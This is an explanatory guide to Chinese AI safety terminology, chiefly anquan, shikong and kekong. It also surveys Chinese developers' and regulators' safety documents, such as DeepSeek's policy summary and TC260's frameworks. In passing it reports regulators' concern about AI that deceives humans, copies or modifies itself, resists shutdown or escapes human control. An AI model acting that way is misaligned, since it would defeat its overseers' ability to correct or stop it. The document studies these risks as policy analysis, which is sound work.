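# Translating Chinese AI safety terms and finding developers' safety documents

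## Which Chinese documents count as AI safety documents, and who writes them

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It usually lists the risks it covers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes how the developer tests for them. It also sets levels of risk at which stronger safeguards apply, and gives a person or committee the power to hold a model back. Anthropic published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

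In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish documents of this kind. They agreed to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*).

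Chinese organisations have since written a good deal about the same risks, but seldom under matching titles. Comparing a Chinese framework with an American one therefore requires finding the document that serves the same purpose, then working out what its terms mean in Chinese. Comparing guidance for the whole Chinese industry with one American company's internal rules will show differences that come only from the choice of documents. Even when the documents are well matched, the word *anquan* (安全) can mislead because it covers both "safety" and "security".

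Each Chinese term first appears in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, with its characters and an English meaning. Later mentions use only the pinyin or the English. The pinyin has no tone marks, so words with the same spelling can be told apart only by their characters.

### The issuing bodies

Companies write only some of the relevant texts. The main issuers are these:

- Developers publish policies, model cards and release announcements. DeepSeek, for example, put a summary of its risk policy on its website on 3 December 2026.
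- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is a consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It led the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024, which 17 companies signed.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes standards and guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026, according to the newsletter Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.
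- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, makes binding rules. In July 2023 it issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services together with six other agencies.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, jointly wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0.

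These bodies overlap a good deal. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the CAC often works through TC260's frameworks instead of writing new binding law. The same people also appear in several bodies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* covered a new group that first met on 31 March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs came from the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre for security evaluation, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

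CAICT also announced the 2024 commitments. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives them more weight than an industry pledge would have in the West. As a precedent, Singer cites an industry pledge that AIIA working groups drew up in 2019 and 2020. The groups' recommendations became the foundation for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is a reason to read the commitments as a possible preview of regulation, though it does not make them enforceable now.

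### Kinds of document and their legal weight

Ng's *AI Policy in China* orders the layers of Chinese AI policy from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The table follows the same order and ends with the texts that companies write for themselves.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Legal weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (*fa*, 法) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
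| Measures (*banfa*, 办法) | Ministries and regulators | Binding on the organisations they cover | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Mandatory national standard (*biaozhun*, 标准; code GB) | National standards authorities | Binding | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (code GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a law, rule or contract calls for it | GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services |
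| Framework (*kuangjia*, 框架) | A standards committee, laboratory or company | None of its own | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Commitments (*chengnuo*, 承诺) | An industry body, with company signatories | Voluntary | AI Safety Commitments, 2024 |
| Policy summary (*zhengce zhaiyao*, 政策摘要) | A developer | The company's own rules | DeepSeek's summary, December 2026 |
| Model card (*moxing ka*, 模型卡) | A developer | None of its own; describes one model | The card that DeepSeek promises with each general-purpose model |

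A high-ranking legal document may add few requirements. China's revised Cybersecurity Law includes a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the clause created no new legal requirements. A text with *fa* in its title may also not be in force. For example, Chinese experts have written their own draft AI laws, which are not legally binding. Concordia AI's newsletter covered these drafts in October 2026.

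Measures more often contain concrete duties. The 2023 rules on generative AI regulate the companies that offer such services to the public, though they also contain a general principle, which Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, translates as "equal emphasis on development and security". Measures on AI ethics review, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covered in spring 2026, require companies to set up ethics committees. DeepSeek's policy puts an "AI science and technology ethics committee" in charge of carrying it out. Chinese rules already call for such a committee, though an American reader could easily mistake it for purely voluntary corporate governance.

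Chinese frontier labs tend to treat safety more as compliance than as a research priority of their own, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a report on the World AI Conference in Shanghai. If that is right, a comparison limited to voluntary company policies leaves out the rules that shape much of what these labs do. Those rules may not cover the same topics as a frontier safety framework, however, since the same report found that regulators were mostly concerned with content and information security.

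TC260's framework is non-binding guidance for the whole sector, so developers can ignore it without breaking the law. Version 2.0, from 2025, added material on open-source models, employment and catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Only reputation binds companies to these commitments, and the signatories have changed over time. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 text. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent when the organisers repeated and slightly expanded the commitments at the Shanghai conference in 2025. In 2026 the AIIA added a separate set on the safety of AI agents, with 13 signatories. "Signed the Chinese safety commitments" can therefore refer to at least three lists of companies. There is also a dispute over how much of the 2024 text concerns frontier risk at all.

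A model card records facts about one model. Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the fullest account of what DeepSeek intends to put in its cards. The company lists the model's version, architecture, size, licence, intended uses and known limits, and describes the training data and how it handled personal information in that data. With each release, DeepSeek also states that it has assessed the model under its policy, and gives the risk areas covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for the release decision. A card like this can show whether a company applied its policy to a given model, but the rules are in the policy.

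Outside evaluations are a separate kind of evidence because they contain findings about a developer's models and no promises by the developer. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess its model V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round of CAICT tests in July 2025 that covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, with most of the results anonymised.

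### "Policy" and "framework" in English

English coverage of DeepSeek's document blurs these distinctions. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) calls it a "risk-management framework", while Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* calls it an "internal policy". Both labels have a basis in the Chinese. The title contains *zhengce* (政策, "policy"), and the company describes the policy in the text as an "internal framework" (*neibu kuangjia*, 内部框架), according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) in 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). Both English labels drop the word *zhaiyao*, "summary". A summary may leave out procedures that the full policy contains, so a missing detail is weaker evidence than it would be in a complete text.

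"Framework" is harder to interpret, because *kuangjia* is as broad as the English word. TC260's framework is guidance for an entire industry, the one from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets out how to manage frontier risks, and DeepSeek's governs its own releases. Only the last two resemble what an American developer means by a frontier safety framework. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, highlighted TC260's Framework 2.0 and the commitments of the 17 companies, neither of which is an individual developer's framework.

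"Policy" can mean a company's rules or a government's whole approach. Ng's talk on "AI policy" is about the state's regulations and standards, while Yicai Global's headline uses the word for one firm's document. "Standard" is also used loosely. In its summary of a TC260 practice guide on responding to AI emergencies, Concordia AI called the document "guidelines" in one sentence and "the standard" in the next. These English terms don't show that a TC260 practice guide ranks below a national standard.

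DeepSeek's text notes that people speak of both "systemic" and "frontier" risks, but it uses "systemic" for both. An English search for "frontier safety framework" could therefore miss this text, even though it is the closest equivalent from any Chinese company.

How reliable an English term is also depends on who chose it. An official English version comes from the body that issued the Chinese text. Examples are the English half of TC260's bilingual Framework 2.0 and DeepSeek's explanation of how it trains its models. A third-party translation comes from a research centre, newsletter or news outlet that did not write the document. ChinAI, for example, translates *anquan* as "Safety/Security". A machine translation comes from software, including language models, whether or not a person has checked it.

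### What developers had published by early December 2026

The list below separates texts that apply across a developer's models from statements about a single release.

| Developer | Document or statement | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, with Concordia AI | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, version 2.0 | Full framework |
| DeepSeek | Policy summary, 3 December 2026 | All releases, in four risk areas |
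| Moonshot | Announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | One model; cyber risk |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Seoul commitments, 2024; staged release of GLM-5.3, 2026 | A general promise; one model |
| Alibaba, Tencent | Measures against misuse, in Reuters' reporting | Particular safeguards |

Among the companies, DeepSeek comes closest to a full framework. Its 12-page summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cheng says it sets out tests and thresholds for each area, sorts models into three tiers that determine how DeepSeek may release them, and describes safeguards from training through to the period after release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the summary borrows red-line categories from the Shanghai framework. An ethics committee of at least seven members must approve models in the upper two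 tiers before DeepSeek publishes their weights, the parameters that let anyone download and run a model. Liu (刘, 2026) adds in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will follow their own safety rules when those conflict with commercial interests. The summary was only days old, and no release had yet tested it.

Moonshot's statement is narrower. On 24 October 2026, the company announced that it had reduced its new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot also gave a reason that sounds like a general rule. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release open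 weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A framework would specify how Moonshot measures that frontier and who decides when a model has passed it, but the announcement only gives an aim and describes what the company did to one model.

Z.ai is a different case because it promised to publish. AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The staged release of GLM-5.3, which Concordia AI's newsletter covered in September 2026, is a safeguard for one model and would not by itself meet that promise. According to the same newsletter, ByteDance has set up a new safety department, but this is an organisational change, not a published policy. The reporting on Alibaba and Tencent describes particular measures against misuse but no framework that applies to all their models. Either company may have one that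 is unpublished or published only in Chinese.

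## Anquan: one word for safety and security

Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, so a writer who needs to keep them apart has to add other words. In English, safety means protection from accidents and unintended harm, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose of a drug. Security means protection from people who set out to do damage, such as a thief trying to copy a company's model weights.

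English writing on AI does not keep to these definitions either. Helping someone build a biological weapon involves an adversary, so it ought to count as a security matter, yet American developers put it at the centre of their safety frameworks. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. People also disagree about what "AI safety" should cover. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, notes that some people in AI policy see the focus on catastrophic risks as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American institutes, specifies what kind of "AI safety" work each one does, because the phrase is loose in both languages.

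### The compounds

Often the word in front of *anquan* settles the sense.

| Compound | Usual English | What it covers in writing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| *guojia anquan* (国家安全) | national security | Threats to the state, including military and political ones |
| *wangluo anquan* (网络安全) | cybersecurity | Attacks on networks and software; also the field in which TC260 sets standards |
| *shuju anquan* (数据安全) | data security | Leaks, theft and tampering with training data |
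| *neirong anquan* (内容安全) | content security or content safety | Output that is illegal, obscene or politically sensitive |
| *gonggong anquan* (公共安全) | public safety or public security | Disasters, industrial accidents, food and drugs |
| *shengwu anquan* (生物安全) | biosafety or biosecurity | Laboratory accidents and deliberate biological attacks |
| *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) | AI safety or AI security | Potentially all of the above |

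The English translation of *anquan* can change within one document, depending on the word beside it. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years, issued a decision with a passage on public security. As Sheehan describes it, the passage covers food and drug safety, "biosafety and biosecurity", the cybersecurity system and the safety of AI. The Chinese text uses *anquan* for all of these, but the official translators used both "safety" and "security" for biology and only "safety" for AI.

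Neither "safety" nor "security" fits *neirong anquan* ("content *anquan*") well, because the regulator objects to forbidden output whether a user provokes it or the model produces it unprompted. China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out what Sheehan translates as "safety/security evaluations". Their purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed people's rights. An English summary that used only "safety evaluations" would suggest something much closer to a test for dangerous capabilities.

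*Guojia anquan* (national security) also covers more than an American reader might expect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises an essay on AI and national security from a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The risks it lists include cyberattacks, deepfakes, social disruption and China developing AI more slowly than other countries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* covers an essay by Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, who argues that existential risks from AI belong on the national security agenda. A Chinese text that treats AI as a national security issue may therefore be discussing catastrophic risks.

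The slogan *fazhan he anquan* (发展和安全), "development and security", sets *anquan* against economic growth without specifying what *anquan* covers. Officials can use it to argue for either caution or faster development. At Davos in January 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared the relationship to driving on a highway, where a driver cannot accelerate with confidence without working brakes. *Anquan* in this sense is close to English "safety". Sheehan cites an older party phrase that says failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. There *anquan* means national security, and the phrase is an argument for moving faster.

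Translators can also change the emphasis by reordering "development" and "safety". The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network of institutes that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, has safety first in its English name. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) has development first, and has "research network" where the English has "Association".

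### Where the English word changed the meaning

In 2018 CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, published a white paper on *rengong zhineng anquan*. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) gives excerpts in English and translates *anquan* as "security" in the title. The white paper covers hacking and espionage, as the English title suggests, but it traces the risks to immature technology as well as to malicious use, and mentions algorithms that nobody can explain. It places biased training data under data security and structural unemployment under "societal security". Another category, using AI to protect society, includes censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. DigiChina's translators switched to "safety" in places, for example when CAICT recommends pilot schemes for supervising self-driving cars and service robots. Someone searching for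 early Chinese work on "AI safety" could easily miss the paper because of its English title.

A 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, the director of a major state laboratory, shows the same problem more clearly. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites it under the English title "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". The paper deals with an AI system that improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking. According to Sheehan, Gao and his co-authors argued that the default outcome would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. English-speaking researchers would readily call this topic AI safety.

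The translators made the opposite choice for the generative AI standard. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), code GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its official English title contains "Basic security requirements", but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used "Basic Safety Requirements" in its May 2026 translation of the full text. A translator's note explains that CSET chose "safety" because the standard mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

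That reasoning suits some of the standard better than the rest. An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or harm to health
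- two failures of accuracy or reliability in services with higher requirements, such as medical information.

The last two are safety problems in the ordinary English sense, and so are some of the violations of rights. Subversion is harder to classify. An American reader would take "safety" to mean preventing malfunctions or catastrophic risks and "security" to mean defences against hackers, and so wouldn't expect a list that begins with threats to the political system. For this document, "content security" would be more informative, at least for the rules on training data and output.

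CSET switched from "safety" to "security" for rules on software vulnerabilities and on separating a model's training environment from the one where it runs. The rules for models that run on a user's device require a "security module" to conduct "safety reviews" of generated content. The introduction names two companion standards whose Chinese titles both contain *anquan*, but the English title of the one on data annotation has "Safety Specifications" and that of the one on training data has "Security Specifications". These choices are reasonable, but they mean that counts of each English word reflect the translator's decisions.

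The official English is no more consistent. TC260, which administers the generative AI standard, used "security" in the English title of the standard's February 2024 predecessor. That September, the committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework. The English text, as reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), uses "safety" in its title and headings. The switch from "security" to "safety" does not show that the committee had changed its subject.

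The same difficulty appears in news coverage of DeepSeek's 2025 disclosure about its training methods. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* quotes the company as having "always prioritised AI security", but of the harms in the article, only "abuse" involves an adversary. DeepSeek also warned that its models would sometimes invent facts, and described filtering out hate speech and pornography and checking the data for statistical bias. Someone comparing companies from English news alone might conclude that DeepSeek was promising to guard its systems, when most of the disclosure concerns the quality and content of its models' output.

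### The argument over convergence

The translation of the Third Plenum decision has attracted more attention than these titles because it bears on whether Chinese policy has taken up the same risks as AI safety work elsewhere. Concordia AI pointed out that the official English version used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents used "security". The Chinese word had not changed, so the English wording alone is weak evidence of a change in policy.

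Sheehan instead relies on context to interpret *anquan*, which is ambiguous. He accepts that Chinese leaders long used the word for something other than technical AI safety. When they called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. But from about 2020, he writes, prominent scientists such as Gao and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao began to discuss catastrophic risks in public. Sheehan considers this politically important because senior academics in China often have more influence on policy than their American peers.

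Sheehan then traces the idea through official documents. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023. Sheehan argues that the clause on AI in the Third Plenum decision, issued nine months later, cannot refer to the content of chatbots' answers, which the decision mentions briefly in a separate section. The clause appears in a subsection on disasters, public health and other large-scale threats to the public. Concordia AI reports that a Politburo session in February 2025 also grouped AI with disaster prevention, workplace accidents, and food and drugs, and that the revised national emergency plan lists it beside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

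This supports the claim that *rengong zhineng anquan* can refer to large public dangers, but it does not establish which ones. Sheehan calls the overall picture mixed. An official explainer of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and international relations, but none of the extreme risks. A later article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

In January 2025, Singer, also at Carnegie, compared the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 with the Seoul commitments and found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries.

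In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, called this an "imagined convergence" and used the December commitments as his main example of how the shared word could mislead. *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), which drew on an interview with Sheehan, had suggested that Chinese attitudes might be at a turning point.

Colville's argument depends on the generative AI standard. The 17 companies that signed the commitments had known since at least February 2024 that the standard was coming, and ten of them had contributed to it. The standard's list of drafters confirms that number if subsidiaries are counted as their parent companies. The commitments and the standard both deal with testing models before release. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks and is updated at least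 once a month. A set of sample questions, written partly by an organisation that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville infers that the signatories probably understood "AI safety and security" as the standard does, with political security first.

He adds that companies cannot legally launch a model in China until they have filed it with the Cyberspace Administration. The standard is voluntary, but this requirement gives it more weight. Concordia AI gives a similar account of the filing process, in which companies test their models against questions based on TC260's list of risks and regulators get access before release. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had completed the process.

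Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave statements about the government's work but named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. These answers are good evidence that content rules shape Chinese models, but weaker evidence of what *anquan* means in the commitments, since a company can restrict political answers under one document and use the word differently in another. The weakest part of his argument is the step from the standard to the commitments, and the obvious way to check it is to read the text of the commitments.

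### What the companies promised in December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has "Safety" in its English title and moves between "safety", "security" and "safety and security" in the body. It contains six commitments:

1. Companies will set up safety teams, name a person in charge and manage risk throughout development and deployment.
2. They will test models before release, with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
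3. They will protect training data and business data, including against poisoning, the planting of corrupt data.
4. They will secure their hardware and software and test them for ways in.
5. They will tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks.
6. They will research the risks of frontier applications such as agents and robots.

The third and fourth commitments are about security in the strict English sense. The others could cover both senses, and few of them specify a harm. In the testing commitment, the companies promise to focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on model performance in fields such as health care, finance and law. The research commitment is the most specific. It lists bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and its English version uses "security risks" for all of these.

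The Chinese commitments give little direct support to Colville's reading. They do not mention socialist values or forbidden political content, so he has to bring those in from the standard. Singer acknowledges that his reading also has a gap, because the Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks and the Chinese text has none. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the Seoul signatories also agreed, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The Chinese companies made no such promise. The two texts therefore overlap more clearly in their procedures, such as red-teaming and disclosure, than in the dangers they list.

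The evidence is mixed. CAICT asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI reports that CAICT referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so it probably had more than political content in mind. But the AI Safety Benchmark that CAICT and the alliance launched in April 2024 dealt mostly with ethics, data and content, with a few questions on hazardous chemicals and on hostility to humanity.

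Alibaba, one of the signatories, described its methods in an April 2025 report. They included red-teaming and Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique that trains a model to follow written principles. Concordia AI found that the work mostly served compliance with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. This illustrates Colville's strongest point, that developers can use the same techniques for different aims, although the commitments do not prove it.

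In July 2025 several Chinese institutes published an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The Chinese title still has a single *anquan*, but the English title now uses both "security" and "safety", in that order. In one place, the English version translates *anquan zhili* (安全治理), "safety governance", as "safety, security and governance", which turns one idea into three. The research commitment also changed in substance. Its English version no longer mentions bias or "uncontrollable elements", and the companies instead promise to assess and prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. This change brings the text closer to American frameworks on misuse, which they also address, but moves it further from them on the behaviour of the AI system itself.

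The English copy of the December text also lists two signatories under names other than their brand names, so a search for "DeepSeek" or "MiniMax" finds nothing. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of part of its Chinese name, and MiniMax appears under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu.

### The evidence from 2026

Asia Society's report from the 2026 World AI Conference contains two different accounts of what the word means. Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical or biological misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities. Paul Triolo wrote that *anquan* had more often referred to public safety and social stability than to the risks discussed in the West, but that this was beginning to change. His main example of the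 change was Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as a matter of engineering and testing throughout a model's life.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin described regulators and companies, while Triolo drew mostly on research institutes. Graylin also noticed growing interest in loss of control at some of these institutes. Sheehan and Singer (2025) had similarly distinguished between binding and non-binding documents in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They wrote that control of politically sensitive content had been the main force behind China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so. The newer concerns, such as weapons and loss of human control, appeared in TC260's non-binding framework. Sheehan and Colville therefore largely agree about binding rules.

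TC260 used *anquan* for different sets of risks in its national generative AI standard and its voluntary framework. In the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the committee told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the first draft of the standard left these long-term risks out, and none of them is among the 31 risks in the final version. Four months after that draft, the committee included loss of control and biological misuse in its voluntary framework.

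DeepSeek's policy summary is a stronger objection to Colville's argument. The company helped draft the content standard and signed the 2024 commitments, yet its own policy covers the kind of severe risks found in American frameworks. A company can therefore follow the content rules and still write about such risks, so its involvement in drafting the standard is a poor guide to what else it publishes. The summary does not show what DeepSeek meant by *anquan* in 2024. In Chinese reports, the policy's name refers to "systemic risk" and does not include *anquan*, which makes it easier to understand in this case.

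The evidence suggests that the meaning of *anquan* varies with the writer and the type of document. It can now include catastrophic risks, as Sheehan says, but Colville is right that English readers should not assume it does. This ambiguity matters in practice now that AI safety is back on the agenda between the US and Chinese governments, as ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reports. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a modest approach that it calls "AI safety in parallel". Graylin thinks Beijing is more likely to accept proposals about criminals and terrorists misusing AI than proposals about loss of control, although English speakers would call both "AI safety".

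### How to decide the sense of a passage

Four tests help when a translation has only "safety" or only "security", or when the Chinese has *anquan* without a compound.

- The harm. Invented facts and faulty medical advice point to safety, and stolen data points to security. Subversion or obscenity points to content control.
- The actor. An intruder or saboteur suggests security. If the model does the damage without anyone intending it, "safety" is the better word. Misuse by a customer falls between the two, since English frameworks call it a safety risk.
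- The issuing body. A text from the Cyberspace Administration or TC260 may well include political content, so it is worth looking for a list of risks. This test is the weakest, as TC260's two lists show.
- The neighbouring words. "Reliability" beside *anquan* suggests safety, and "penetration" or "vulnerability" suggests security. The heading above a clause can also help, as it did with the Third Plenum.

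The July 2025 commitments are good for practicing the tests because the Chinese and English versions are both official. The table shows the tests applied to three phrases from the commitments.

| Phrase | Harm and actor | Neighbouring words | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| *anquan shentou ceshi* (安全渗透测试), regular tests of infrastructure | An intruder exploits a weakness | *shentou*, "penetration" | Security |
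| *anquanxing he kekaoxing ceshi* (安全性和可靠性测试), tests of large models in fields such as medicine and law | The model performs badly; no attacker | *kekaoxing*, "reliability" | Safety |
| *anquan fengxian jixian* (安全风险基线), which companies set for themselves | None given | *fengxian jixian*, "risk baseline" | Undecidable |

All three phrases come from the same issuing body, so the issuer does not distinguish them. The other tests also fail for the third phrase. A "risk baseline" could be a maximum share of forbidden answers, like the generative AI standard's rule that at least 90 per cent of sampled output must be free of the 31 risks. It could also be a minimum level of network protection, or a limit on dangerous capabilities, like the limits in American frameworks. The official English does not settle the meaning either, because the December 2024 version has "safety risk baselines" and the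 July 2025 version has "security and safety risk baselines".

For cases like this, Sheehan writes "safety/security" and uses "safety" or "security" alone only where the context is clear. Someone comparing policies can do the same. They should not count the phrase as a Chinese equivalent of a capability threshold unless the company has published the baseline it set.

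## Shikong: what "loss of control" refers to

*Shikong* (失控) combines *shi*, "lose", with *kong*, "control". The word takes no object, and its subject is usually the thing that goes out of control, not the person who was controlling it. For example, *cheliang shikong* (车辆失控) means "the vehicle goes out of control", with no driver mentioned. Writers can name the controller, but lists of AI risks often contain only the two characters, so the reader has to work out from the surrounding text who loses control of what.

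English "loss of control" can also leave out who loses control and of what, but it expands more easily to include both. For example, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

In December 2025, Chinese writing on AI still had no established definition of *shikong*, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual entry by the military law scholar Li Qiang for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li describes two dimensions of the word. Either a thing cannot operate according to set rules or human wishes, or humans lose the ability to operate and manage it. The Chinese text adds that the "thing" may be a person or a machine. The English version has only "a system", so readers can't tell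 from it how ordinary the word is.

Under Li's proposed definition for AI, which also has two parts, a system is out of control if it fails to pursue the goals humans intended or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Taken literally, this covers a chatbot that misreads a question as well as a model that resists shutdown.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. The choice of test would matter for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A company that sets an agent's goals and monitors its work might have overall control of the agent but not effective control of an action that nobody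 ordered.

### Four senses

Chinese texts use *shikong* in at least four ways that bear on AI policy:

- Loss of human control: people can no longer steer a model, change it or shut it down. English writing on AI safety usually means this.
- Malfunction: a system breaks down or behaves erratically. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of *danti shikong* (单体失控), a single unit going out of control, among warehouse robots and other machines that work in groups.
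- Spread: knowledge or technology gets past the rules meant to contain it. Version 2.0 of the framework uses the word for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.
- Disorder: a situation gets out of hand, as in *jumian shikong* (局面失控). The cause may be a rumour or a riot, with no fault in any AI system.

Malfunction is the sense of *shikong* that is easiest to mistake for loss of human control. In 2022 Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* places the remark in a speech about how hard neural networks are to control. Zhang's worries at the time were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud.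 Out of context, the quotation sounds like an announcement that AI had escaped.

Some uses fall between the two senses. A Chinese white paper on AI agents, which Tsinghua CISS quotes, defines *xingwei shikong* (行为失控), "behavioural loss of control", as an agent leaving its preset course with unpredictable physical consequences. The causes it lists are a mismatch in the agent's objectives, a failure to manage resources, and "evolutionary drift". An American researcher would call the mismatch an alignment problem, meaning that the system's goals don't fit its designers' intentions, but would probably call the resource failure a bug.

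The Chinese internet regulator's May 2026 guidelines on agents are similar. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, translates one of the risks they list as "operational loss of control". The risks listed beside it are data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities, which suggests that the term refers to malfunction. But the guidelines require developers to be able to intervene in and block an agent's improper behaviour, and they leave final decisions to the user. These rules would make sense under either reading.

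### "Controllable" by whom

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", does not specify who has control. It often appears in the set phrase *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), "safe, reliable and controllable". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) uses a longer version, asking countries to improve the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI without specifying who should be able to control it.

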